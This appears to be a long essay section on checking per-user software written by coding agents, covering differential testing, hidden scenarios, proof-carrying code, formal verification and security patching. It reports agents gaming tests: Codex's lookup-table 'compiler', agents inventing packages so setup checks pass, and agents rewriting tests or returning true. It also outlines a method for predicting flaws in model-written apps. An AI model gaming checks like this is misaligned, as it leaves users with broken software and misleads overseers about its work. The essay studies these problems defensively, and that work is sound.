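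Differential testing compares programs' outputs on the same inputs. Its main advantage is that nobody needs to know the right answers in advance. Users of whenwords could run the Ruby, Rust and Python copies on 10,000 random times and look only at the times where the phrases differ.

When two copies give different answers, at least one is wrong or the specification allows both. The rounding conflict in SPEC.md is easy to find this way, because copies that round differently return different phrases for the same time. The maintainer can then decide which is right. Many differences between copies of Symphony would be legitimate, such as those in approval policy. Comparing two NanoClaw copies would be harder still, because their owners have chosen different features and the wording of a language model's replies varies each time.

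The 2026 missile programs indicate how well comparing copies works. Suppose a user's copy is one of the 18 that share the 419 failures. A randomly chosen other copy has a 64% chance of lacking the fault (30 of the remaining 47 lack it). If the user compares against two others, the chance that at least one lacks it is 87%. The user also needs an input that reveals the fault, and 10,000 random inputs have about a 98% chance of including one.

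Those odds depend on finding copies without the fault. If every user's agent made the circle mistake, all the copies would agree and comparing them would not reveal the mistake. If two of three copies calculate the wrong circle, the correct copy looks faulty, so someone has to check the disputed answer against the specification instead of counting votes.

Knight and Leveson objected to an early argument for having two versions of safety software, which was that testers could run huge numbers of cases and treat every agreement as a correct answer. Their own results show why trusting agreement is risky. Real systems have used disagreement more cautiously. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for too long. A Swedish railway system turned the signals red if the outputs of its two programs differed. Both systems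 can stop safely, so neither needs to determine which program is right.

Comparing outputs gives only weak evidence about hidden behaviour. A copy that misbehaves only when it receives a secret 64-bit value will match clean copies on every other input. Comparing network connections as well could expose a copy that regularly contacts an unknown server, unless the other copies do the same.

### Different code as protection against attack

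Heartbleed affected so many servers because they ran the same code. The argument for software diversity is that an attack that succeeds against one copy should fail against copies that work differently, much as a disease spreads less easily through a field with several varieties of crop. Operating systems already use this idea when they place a program's data at different memory addresses each time it starts, so that an attack that relies on a particular address will usually fail.

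Per-user builds could offer some of the same protection, because an exploit that depends on the exact layout of one program may not work on another. But many flaws don't depend on layout. If an application puts a visitor's text directly into a database command, an attacker can often use similar text against any other application that does the same, whatever its language or variable names. Per-user builds protect against such a flaw only to the extent that agents don't repeat it.

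Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, found that they often do. Their method works as follows:

1. The attacker asks a model to write a set of web applications and runs security scanners on the code.
2. The attacker makes a table that links visible features, such as a login form or file upload, to the flaws that often accompany them.
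3. The attacker looks at the features of someone else's application, written by the same model, and looks up the likely flaws without seeing its source.

The test covered six models and 1,050 generated programs. According to one scanner, 69.4% of unseen applications in the main benchmark had at least one of the flaws that the table listed for them, compared with 10.1% for random lists of the same length. The table listed an average of about five types of flaw per application, and about 20 practice applications were enough to build it. It also worked on kinds of application it had not covered, such as a shop when the attacker had studied only blogs and other sites.

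With the other scanner, using the wrong model's table lowered the share of flaws found by an average of 16.4 percentage points. Models therefore have their own habits but also share many. A smaller study, *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), supports this. It gave three models identical requests for small automation scripts and found the same types of flaw in the same kinds of script. For example, all the scripts that watched a folder could end up reading or writing files elsewhere on the machine. Only three flaws were unique to one model.

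Kordonsky and colleagues predicted scanner warnings rather than working attacks, although a manual check found that 82% of one scanner's warnings and 74% of the other's were real insecure patterns. To use such predictions, an attacker has to know or guess which model wrote the application. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that separately generated copies have different weaknesses.

Even if their flaws were truly independent, separate copies would spread the risk differently without removing it. Suppose each piece of code has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and a program has 1,000 users. With shared code, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are exposed and a 99% chance that nobody is. With separate copies, about ten users are exposed, and at least one almost certainly is. The expected number of exposed users is ten in both cases. Separate copies help prevent a sudden failure everywhere,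 which is valuable for something like the internet's encryption. But they leave each user's risk at 1%, and they give an attacker who will accept any victim a better chance of finding one.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

The faults described so far have been mistakes, but an agent can also pass the tests without building the program they are meant to check. Because it can see the whenwords tests while it works, it could write a `timeago` that passes all 36 tests by looking up the published answers and returns "just now" for any other input.

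Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible tests can mislead. They gave agents 30 tasks, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents saw the specification and a set of tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then combined the same features, without adding requirements. The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

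Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap between visible and hidden results was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Program size explained only part of the variation, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

The most extreme example came from Codex, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved their outputs, and produced a 2,900-line table that returned the saved output for each known program. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher.

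Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked alone but not together. One database passed every visible test for joining, grouping and filtering data, but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined these operations in the same query. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", the usual term for earning a high score without achieving the goal behind it. That label is too broad, since a gap can also appear when the agent makes an honest attempt but leaves the program incomplete. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes the same point, and counts only programs that copy test values or return fixed answers as reward hacking. The distinction makes little difference to users, who receive a broken database either way.

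Publishing more tests helps only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues showed the agents tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points.

Agents can also fit their code to the tests in less obvious ways. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that was repairing Carbon, a date and time library for PHP. The agent based a condition on the settings in a visible test, so the condition might not work for other settings. Similar shortcuts happen during installation. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents replaced missing packages with invented ones so that setup checks would pass. Telling agents not to do this made it less common but did not stop it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The samples were small.

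For whenwords, writing the real functions is probably easier than cheating, because the rules are short. Cheating is a greater risk for something like Attractor, which has thousands of lines of requirements that have to work together.

### Tests that the agent cannot see

Soon after StrongDM's team stopped writing code by hand, its agents found that `return true` passes a narrowly written test. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) explains that an agent can also rewrite a test stored beside the code to match whatever the code does.

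The team therefore describes complete tasks from a user's point of view, calls them scenarios, and often stores them where the coding agents can't see them. A scenario might follow a new employee who requests access to a document and receives it. Because the software contains language models and can behave differently each time, the team runs each scenario many times and uses another model to judge the results:

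satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs

StrongDM had agents build imitations of services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs so that it could run thousands of test scenarios an hour. According to Willison, the agents worked from the public documentation and aimed for full compatibility with the services' popular client libraries. Tests against an imitation can include failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real service. But the imitation may be inaccurate, so software that passes these tests could still fail with the real service.

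Hidden scenarios prevent an agent from memorising the answers, but Stanford Law School warns that the judging model may still miss the same errors as the agent that built the software. Di Santi would use checks that a computer can carry out exactly instead of model judges, which is possible for prices but harder for a conversation. StrongDM's account explains the method, but McCarthy reports no satisfaction scores or later failure rates to show how well it works.

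This method is harder to use for per-user builds. StrongDM controls both the agents and the scenarios, whereas a public project has to send its tests to every user, whose agent can then read them. A maintainer could instead run a service that sends inputs to a finished copy and compares the copy's outputs with its own. If the service told the agent which inputs had failed, the agent could learn the tests over many attempts, and passing every test would then no longer support the 3/n bound.

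Fresh random inputs avoid that problem, because an agent cannot memorise answers for inputs that have not been generated yet. A user could generate 10,000 random timestamps after the agent has finished and run the tests without giving it access to them. But the user still needs correct phrases to compare the results with. Copies from other agents can provide these only if they do not share the same mistake, and a trusted reference implementation would be a shared program that someone has to write and audit. For whenwords, one well-reviewed Python version could check the copies in every other language, and Python users could install it instead of having an agent build a new copy.

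## Machine-checked proofs for each copy

A million random tests would almost certainly miss a hidden command that `timeago` runs for only one secret 64-bit timestamp. A mathematical proof can cover all 2⁶⁴ timestamps. It shows that the code meets a formal specification, which states in logic what the code must do. People and agents can write such proofs in proof assistants like Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), where a small program called the kernel checks every step.

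For most software, finding the steps of a proof used to take far more work than the result was worth. Agents are changing that. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers proofs one of the best uses for language models, because it does no harm if a model invents nonsense. The checker rejects the invalid proof, and the agent has to try again. An agent could therefore deliver a proof with each user's build.

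### Proof-carrying code

The idea is older than language models. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating system to be able to run a stranger's code safely. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, develops the method in detail:

1. The user publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations that the code may perform and the conditions for each, and it describes what the code can assume when it starts and must guarantee when it finishes.
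2. The producer writes the code and derives a verification condition from it. This is a logical formula whose truth implies that the code obeys the policy. The producer finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the code.
3. The user's checker derives the formula again from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that formula.
4. If the proof is valid, the user can run the code any number of times without further checks. Otherwise the user rejects the code.

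Suppose a compiled `date_range` function receives the address a of two timestamps, which are next to each other in memory and take up 8 bytes each. The policy lets the function read those two numbers and nothing else. Necula's rules attach a condition to each instruction that reads memory, so for an honest copy the formula is

readable(a) ∧ readable(a + 8) → readable(a) ∧ readable(a + 8)

where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". The left side is what the function can assume, and the right side is what its two read instructions need. The proof is trivial. If the code also reads the next 8 bytes, which might hold part of a password, the formula becomes

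readable(a) ∧ readable(a + 8) → readable(a) ∧ readable(a + 8) ∧ readable(a + 16)

and nothing in the policy makes it possible to prove this. Heartbleed was a similar mistake.

For each loop in a program, the producer has to supply an invariant, a fact that holds at the start of every pass. Finding invariants can be hard, but that is the producer's job, and checking them is mechanical. A simple version of Necula's proof checker takes only a couple of pages of code. In one test, hand-written machine code for filtering network traffic ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters in an interpreted language, whose interpreter has to check memory accesses as the filter runs.

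### Why the user need not trust the builder

If a sabotaged model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it. If someone alters the code later, the checker derives a different formula, which the old proof usually does not prove. If the old proof still works, the altered code obeys the policy too. A bad builder can leave the user without a program, but a sound checker will not accept one that violates the policy.

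Signed records do not offer this protection. In the earlier example of a poisoned web page, the record was accurate even though `timeago` sent every timestamp to a stranger. A program can send data only through a system call, which asks the operating system to do it. If the policy for whenwords forbids system calls, no valid proof exists for that copy. The same policy excludes the hidden command triggered by a secret timestamp, because starting a command also requires a system call. Reviewers can agree on this policy without settling how `timeago` should round.

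The user has to get the policy and the checker from a source other than the agent. An agent that can edit files on the user's machine could replace either one with a version that accepts everything, so the check should run after the session, somewhere the agent can't access.

Users who rely on the same policy and checker can share the cost of auditing them, as they would with one shared program, even if their copies have completely different code and proofs. For 1,000 different copies, reviewers examine only one policy and one checker, and computers check the 1,000 proofs.

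### Proving a compiler once, or checking each translation

Another approach is to prove something about the builder. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved it correct in Rocq, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. In simplified form, its theorem is:

for every source program s, if CompCert compiles s into t, then t behaves as s requires

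The proofs for the CompCert compiler take eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), but they cover every program that anyone compiles with it. Any mistake in the source program remains in the compiled program.

Nobody can currently prove such a theorem about Claude Code, because its input is prose, which has no exact meaning to preserve.

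In translation validation, a third method, a separate checker compares t with s after every compilation and accepts t only if it can establish that the two behave alike. The compiler itself doesn't have to be proved correct. Both s and t need a precise meaning, so the method suits an agent that translates existing code better than one that starts from SPEC.md. *lf-lean* describes a related project by Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, whose agents translated material from Rocq to Lean. People defined once how to generate a specification for any such translation, and a machine verified each result. The company reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification.

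| | Verified compiler | Translation validation | Proof-carrying code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | Every output of one compiler | One output, compared with its source | One program, compared with a policy |
| When someone needs a new proof | When the compiler changes | After every translation | When the program changes |
| Can the builder be a coding agent? | No | Yes, if it starts from code or formal text | Yes |

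A project can combine these methods. For example, an agent could prove a property of its C source, and the user could compile that source with CompCert so that the property also holds for the machine code.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose the formal specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in order:

out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j

If a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The proof is very short, and any sound checker will accept it.

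The specification therefore has to connect the output with the input. Requiring both lists to contain the same values is not enough, because a function that removes duplicates would still pass. The specification has to count each value:

count(v, out) = count(v, in) for every value v

Here are three possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3]:

| Output | In order | Same values | Same count of each value |
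|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Yes | No | No |
| [1, 3] | Yes | Yes | No |
| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A formal specification can leave a choice open, just as a prose one can. The full specification of a sorting function requires the output to be in order and to contain each item as many times as the input does. For a list of numbers, only one output meets both requirements, so all copies that satisfy the specification agree. If the function sorts messages by the minute they arrived, two messages from the same minute can appear in either order, so the copies may differ.

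A theorem can also be true regardless of what the function does. One that starts with "for every timestamp that is both earlier and later than the reference time" holds for any function, because no such timestamp exists. Reviewers can check a specification by trying to prove it for a deliberately wrong function. If the proof succeeds, the specification is too weak.

Evidence from mathematics suggests that agents often prove the wrong statement. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files (13%) that came with OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers in October did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. A checker cannot detect this error because it does not compare the file with the paper. If agents wrote a separate specification for each of 1,000 copies and made such mistakes at the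 same rate, about 130 users would have a proof of the wrong specification. The rate for software may be quite different, but the risk is a good reason for projects to publish one reviewed formal specification and have every agent prove that its copy meets it, without changing the specification.

Lean users can check a submitted proof against a separately supplied statement with a tool called comparator. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs.

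Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a verification company that sells this expertise, but the OpenAI files support their argument. They also point out that formalising a program is useful even if it does not settle whether the program is correct. The head of Claude Code had a model formalise the Claude Agent SDK, which NanoClaw relies on, and got 16 code changes that fixed bugs, including timing errors between parallel tasks.

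### From seL4 to 123 libraries

The best-known example of how much work such proofs used to take is seL4, a verified microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years, with 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on large numbers of generated inputs. The work had three steps:

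1. The team took existing OSS-Fuzz tests, each of which passes data to part of a library, and turned the expected result into a theorem about the compiled test program.
2. Claude wrote a proof of the theorem, sometimes after fixing bugs in the library.
3. Rocq's kernel checked the proof.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 fuzz-test entry points that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V, a type of processor, and assume a particular model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory.

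| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One microkernel | 239 test programs for 123 libraries |
| Main property | The code does what a detailed specification requires | The program does not crash on inputs under 64 MB |
| Length of proofs | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |
| Time | 20 person-years | A few weeks |

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) is the source of the 180 million figure. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that a binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the existing tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

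Anthropic's announcement has 15 authors. Even if all of them had worked full-time for six weeks, the total would be less than two person-years. But Anthropic's project was less ambitious than seL4. A `timeago` that returns "just now" for every input would satisfy the project's main property because it never crashes, but a specification like seL4's would rule it out. According to OpenNET, Claude did prove one stronger result of that kind, that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library follows the published format.

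The libraries are shared software, so one proof covers everyone who runs the same compiled file under the same assumptions. A per-user build needs its own proof, and a new one each time the agent changes the code. Claude failed to prove some of the targets it tried. An owner whose agent cannot find a proof has to do without the program, change it, or run it without a proof.

### Writing the program and the proof together

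Claude mostly had to take the libraries as they were, but an agent that writes a new program can choose code that is easier to reason about. Necula suggests, for example, that the producer could insert a check before a program reads from a list, so that the program provably never reads past the end.

In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, Gopinathan (2026) had agents write a program and its proof together. The program prints the output of a children's counting game in which players replace certain numbers with words. It is 1,053 lines of assembly code, and one Lean theorem covers every byte it prints when running on up to 64 parallel threads. Once they had a verified version, the agents could keep rewriting it for speed. Even its slowest run, at 334 GB per second, was faster than the fastest recorded human-written program on the same machine.

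For per-user builds, the interesting part is that the theorem fixes the whole output and leaves the code free. whenwords could work the same way. If d is the number of seconds since an event, its formal specification might begin:

timeago(d) = "just now" for 0 ≤ d ≤ 44

timeago(d) = "1 minute ago" for 45 ≤ d ≤ 89

No agent could prove this for a copy that switches at 50 seconds, even if the published tests happen to miss those five seconds.

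### The trusted base of a proof

The trusted base of a proof is everything that has to be sound for the result to hold on a real machine. It includes:

- the checker;
- the formal specification;
- the model of the processor, the operating system and any libraries without proofs of their own;
- the compiler and the runtime (the support code that runs alongside a program), if the proof is about source code.

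An experiment from April 2026 shows why the last two matter. Ten agents had written lean-zip, a version of zlib in Lean, and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original for any data under 1 GB. (Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method.) *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that Claude attacked a copy that had no proofs or documentation. In about 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the Lean code but two bugs elsewhere.

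The first was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file could claim to contain several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve enough memory. The second was in Lean's own runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, but the computer kept only the last 64 bits of that sum. For the largest possible n, this gives

(24 + 2⁶⁴ − 1) mod 2⁶⁴ = 23

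The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes but could write far more data than would fit. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. Earlier testing of CompCert similarly found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps.

Proving properties of the compiled program means that the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports such a proof for the x86 processors that most PCs use. This is difficult because the proof has to cover everything in the file, including library code. Before reaching its own code, a simple C program with glibc, the usual Linux support library, executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as one with the smaller library musl on RISC-V. A text-comparison routine takes 14 instructions in musl and 316 in the glibc version that Leip's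 team had to analyse.

Leip's theorem applies to only one processor, so a user with a different one would need to extend the proof before relying on it. The theorem also assumes that the system never refuses a request for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. It allows the program to crash during start-up, as long as every run that gets past start-up ends correctly.

Good projects publish these assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed Lean proofs about SP1, a virtual machine that produces proofs of its own computations. The review lists the standard assumptions that Lean's kernel, the tool that extracts the design for Lean, and the translation of the official RISC-V specification are all correct. It also lists less usual ones, such as the consistency of memory. Keles wants every claim of verification to come with such a list, and would replace "formally verified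 software" with a statement of which properties were verified.

The checker could in principle contain a backdoor like Thompson's, but it is small enough to read and to reimplement independently. Novaknown reports that six checkers accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Users could also run several checkers, although all of them would accept a proof of the wrong specification.

### Harms that a valid proof can miss

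A proof rules out only the behavior its specification forbids. Necula's theorem, for example, guarantees the right kind of result only if the program finishes, so a copy that runs forever can still have a valid proof. An owner who needs an answer within a second has to require that separately.

A program's running time can also reveal secrets. Suppose a function compares a password of eight lower-case letters with a guess, one letter at a time, and stops at the first mismatch. It always gives the right answer, so it satisfies a specification that covers only the answer. But an attacker who can measure the time precisely can work out the letters one by one in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, instead of 26⁸ (about 209 billion). Trail of Bits notes that most programming languages give programmers no way to require constant running time, so compilation may remove this property even from carefully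 written source code. The company has developed extensions to the LLVM compiler to preserve it.

For personal software, misuse of data that the program is allowed to read may be the bigger problem. A NanoClaw copy has to read its owner's messages and send replies. If a faulty feature forwards a private message to the wrong person, a proof of memory safety still holds, because the program performed only permitted operations. The owner could add a rule that text from one conversation never reaches another. But that rule would also forbid a weekly summary of all conversations, so the owner would need exceptions, and data could leak through each one.

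### What personal software can prove

Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear task, and a user interface to the car's seat, which is a matter of comfort and taste. The table applies this distinction to some of the software discussed so far.

| Part | A property that someone could prove | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases for times | Each time difference gives the required phrase | Whether the phrases are helpful |
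| Approval of commands | No command outside a fixed list runs without approval | Which commands belong on the list |
| Message storage | The program returns saved messages unchanged | Which messages it should save |
| Spotify connection | The program checks the server's identity before sending a password | What Spotify's servers do with the data |
| Screen-sharing dialog | Every open window appears exactly once | Whether the dialog is easy to use |
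| A language model's replies | No reply exceeds a length limit | Whether the replies are true |

Agents can make more of a program provable by separating its rules from its appearance and outside connections. In a NanoClaw copy, every outgoing message could pass through one small function that checks the recipient against a list. An agent could prove that this function never passes a message to a recipient who isn't on the list, and the owner could then let agents rewrite the rest of the program freely. This works only if messages cannot leave by another route, and ensuring that requires either a proof about the whole program or a container that blocks all other connections.

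Shared policies are most useful for common requirements, such as memory safety or no network access, which a community can review. When an owner asks for an unusual feature, there is no such community, and the agent may have to write the formal specification as well as the code and the proof. An owner who cannot read logic cannot directly tell whether the specification describes what they wanted. They can ask for concrete examples to check, as with Mitsui's decision pins, but examples cover only the cases that someone thought to include.

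## Security fixes and responsibility when every copy differs

Reviews, tests and proofs all miss some flaws. When users discover one later, somebody has to get a fix to every affected copy. Projects with shared source have a routine for this, but it relies on users checking version numbers to see what code they have, and separately generated copies have no such numbers.

### A flaw in a shared library

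The JavaScript package parse-duration does the same job as the `parse_duration` function in whenwords, turning text like "2 hours 30 minutes" into a number. It finds the numbers and units with a regular expression, a compact pattern for matching text. In February 2025 a researcher showed that some long inputs make this matching so expensive that the program slows down or crashes. OSV's *GHSA-hcrg-fc28-fcg5* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, includes these measurements:

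| Input | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly digits and long runs of dots | 3.40 MB | 729 ms |
| "-1e" and about 4.6 million hyphens | 4.36 MB | 44 ms |
| A long number and about 5.2 million Greek letters | 9.97 MB | Error: call stack full |
| Digits and dots | 189 MB | Crash: out of memory |

A website that lets visitors type in a duration could therefore fail after a single 10 MB request. The repair took four steps:

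1. The maintainer corrected the code and released it as version 2.1.3.
2. The database published an advisory with an identifier, a severity score (7.5 out of 10) and the affected versions, which are all those before 2.1.3.
3. Users, or tools working for them, compared their version number with 2.1.3.
4. Those with an older version installed the new one.

None of these users had to read their own copy, because the version number was enough.

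The case also weakens Breunig's suggestion that libraries without code work best for functions that people can implement and then forget, where continual security fixes aren't needed. This duration parser had a serious flaw, even though a duration parser looks like a perfect example of such a function.

### The same flaw in copies of whenwords

Suppose someone finds the same problem in a Python copy of whenwords that Claude Code wrote. SPEC.md describes what `parse_duration` returns and agents choose how to compute it, so the spec didn't cause the problem. Some of the other copies will use a similar pattern, while others may read the text one character at a time and avoid the flaw, but nobody knows which copies use which method. A signed build record could identify the version of SPEC.md behind each copy, but not the method the agent chose.

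Breunig could respond by changing the specification, by sending agents an instruction, or by sending a test.

A new line in the specification, SPEC.md, could require `parse_duration` to reject any text longer than 1,000 characters, which would prevent the attack whatever method a copy uses. Owners would then have their agents write the library again. Suppose 300 of 1,000 copies have the flaw, and agents reintroduce or introduce it in 2% of the new copies by misapplying the line. If every owner regenerates, 20 copies will have the flaw, and about 14 of those will belong to owners whose old copy didn't have it. Regeneration also replaces the four functions that had nothing wrong with them. Lukaas Kruger, founder of the technology consultancy Klarus, told LeadDev that patching becomes "Update the spec and hope every downstream compilation behaves consistently".

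**Instructing agents to patch.** The project could instead publish a message for owners to give to their agents, telling them to find the code that reads durations, check whether long text can slow it down, add a length limit, and change nothing else. This changes only a few lines, but the agent has to recognise the flaw in code that the message's author has never seen. If agents matched the 71.9% detection rate of the best AI reviewer in Yang and colleagues' tests, about 84 of the 300 flawed copies would stay flawed, though an agent that knows what to look for should do better. Owners should also check the message's signature, as they would for SPEC.md.

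**Sending a test.** A test could give `parse_duration` the 10 MB text and fail if the function crashes or takes longer than a second. A failure would show owners that they have a problem without anyone reading the code. A pass is weaker evidence, because the researcher designed the inputs for one pattern. In the table above, the 3.40 MB input took almost 17 times as long as the larger 4.36 MB one. A copy with a different pattern might handle all four inputs well and be slow on a fifth. Attackers could also use the test against any copy whose owner has not yet repaired it. OSV's advisory includes attack code too, but it names a corrected version that users can install.

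The three work best together. Owners first run the test. If their copy fails, they give their agent the instruction and run the test again with new random text, so that the agent cannot pass by adding an exception for the published input. The new line in SPEC.md then protects copies that agents build later. Changing only the flawed copies also limits new mistakes.

None of this helps owners who never hear about the flaw. If half of them don't respond, about 150 of the 300 flawed copies would stay flawed even with a perfect repair. Users of ordinary packages neglect updates too, but automatic tools can warn them because each installed package has a name and version number. A project like whenwords could get part of this benefit by asking each agent to save a small file with the project's name and the hash of the specification. A tool could then tell the owner to run the new test.

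### How NanoClaw updates copies that differ

NanoClaw avoids much of this difficulty by keeping a shared core with version numbers. OSV's *CVE-2026-56692* (2026) describes a flaw in how the core forwarded files that an agent had attached to a message. The core checked each file's name, but not whether the file was a symbolic link, which points to another file. A manipulated agent could create a link called "report.pdf" that pointed to a private file elsewhere on the machine, and the core would copy out the private file. Version 2.1.17 fixed this. Owners could check their version number, as users of parse-duration did, and this check was reliable for customised copies too, unless the owner had rewritten that part of the core.

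Owners of customised copies also need to install the fix without losing their own changes. NanoClaw therefore asks them to keep every change as a skill, beside the core instead of inside it. The skill for Telegram shows how this works. Under the current documentation, last modified in October 2026, NanoClaw skills no longer merge a branch into the owner's copy. The agent, or a setup program reading the same file, takes these steps:

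1. Download the published Telegram connector and its tests.
2. Copy these files into the owner's source code.
3. Add one line to the core's list of connectors.
4. Install an exact version of the library that the connector needs.
5. Build the program and run the connector's registration test.

The added line is the skill's only point of contact with existing code. The test loads the real list and checks that Telegram is on it. According to NanoClaw's *Writing skills*, the test fails if someone deletes the line, the list no longer loads, or the library is missing. Skill authors have to supply a test like this for every point of contact that affects how the program works. A test that calls the connector's functions directly isn't enough, because it would still pass if the core had stopped using the connector. If a point of contact cannot run inside a test, the author can test the structure of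 the source code instead.

An owner starts an update by asking their coding agent to run the update skill. Most of the work is then done by a fixed program, which NanoClaw's documentation calls the controller:

1. It marks the current code with a backup branch and tag, and combines the new core with the owner's version in a separate folder. If the two conflict, the agent resolves the conflict there.
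2. It refreshes the installed connectors, builds the program and runs all the tests, still in the separate folder.
3. It shows the owner the changed files and asks for confirmation.
4. It stops NanoClaw, saves a snapshot of the databases and settings, and switches to the new code.
5. It waits until the owner or agent has dealt with every change that the project has marked as breaking.
6. It records the new version, restarts NanoClaw and checks for up to 60 seconds that it responds. If this fails, it restores the old code and data automatically.

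The snapshot matters because a new version may reorganise the databases, and restoring only the old code would leave that code with data in the new layout.

After an update, NanoClaw records the version, the commit and a hash of all the source files. Every time it starts, it compares this record with the running code and won't run if they don't match. An owner who pulls in new code another way will therefore find out about the mismatch at the next start.

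The default setting installs only numbered releases, so a security fix on the main branch doesn't reach owners until the next release. According to Tessl's *update-nanoclaw*, a copy of the instructions that agents follow, owners can choose "edge" to get the newest code from that branch.

### Moving changes to a fresh core

Some copies have changed so much that merging them with a new core would cause many conflicts. For these, NanoClaw has a second skill that writes a migration guide. NanoClaw's website describes the process in two phases.

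In the first, small AI agents separate the copy's installed skills from the owner's personal changes. For a simple change, such as a different setting, the guide records only what the owner wanted. For unusual code, such as a connection to a particular outside service, it includes the code so a new agent can reproduce the change without seeing the old copy.

In the second phase, an agent downloads a clean core, reruns each skill, and works through the guide. It then builds and tests the result, and the owner can try it with real data before switching over.

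This is a limited form of regeneration. The core and the published skills are shared code again, and the agent rewrites only the personal changes, with the same freedom as an agent reading SPEC.md. If the guide records "send me a summary every morning", the agent may choose a different time or include different conversations in the new version, unless the guide mentions these details or a test covers them.

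According to the website, owners can undo a migration with one git command because the migration changes only code. But NanoClaw's update instructions warn against treating a git tag as a full rollback. If the new version has reorganised the databases since the switch, an owner would also need a separate data backup.

### What the update method leaves unprotected

NanoClaw's customisation guide states that the method can't protect changes that owners make directly in the core. Edits to a published connector are also at risk, because every refresh overwrites its files. Suppose an owner notices that the Telegram connector writes private messages to a log, and deletes the line that does this. The next update will restore the line unless the project has made the same correction. The owner can recover the edit from git, but only after noticing that it's gone.

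The owner of a personal skill is entirely responsible for its flaws. For example, an agent writing a connector for an unusual chat service might copy the core's old method of forwarding attachments. Updating to version 2.1.17 would fix the core, but the copied method would still follow symbolic links. An owner who checked only the version number would wrongly conclude that they were safe.

The tests at the points of contact also have a narrow purpose, so a connector can be on the list and pass its registration test but still send replies to the wrong person.

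Owners also rely heavily on the project's repository, since each update begins by downloading and running the newest controller. Snyk's *migrate-nanoclaw* (2026), an automated security audit, rated the migration skill medium risk because it downloads outside content that can change what the agent does. The same is true of almost any updater, but it means that an attacker who took over the repository could reach everyone who updates, as Jia Tan nearly did with xz.

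Shared source makes it possible to fix every copy with one release, but the project has to respond to the flaw and make that release. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2026-18991* (2026) on 6 August, describing a flaw in how NanoClaw's agents send files. The attack was already public, and according to the entry, the project had received an early report but had not replied.

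### What regulated firms must show

Kruger's main objection in LeadDev's report concerns firms such as banks. After an incident, they have to establish exactly what code was running and show that someone had tested it and who authorised it. Kruger says incident response becomes "an archaeology problem" if every installation has slightly different code.

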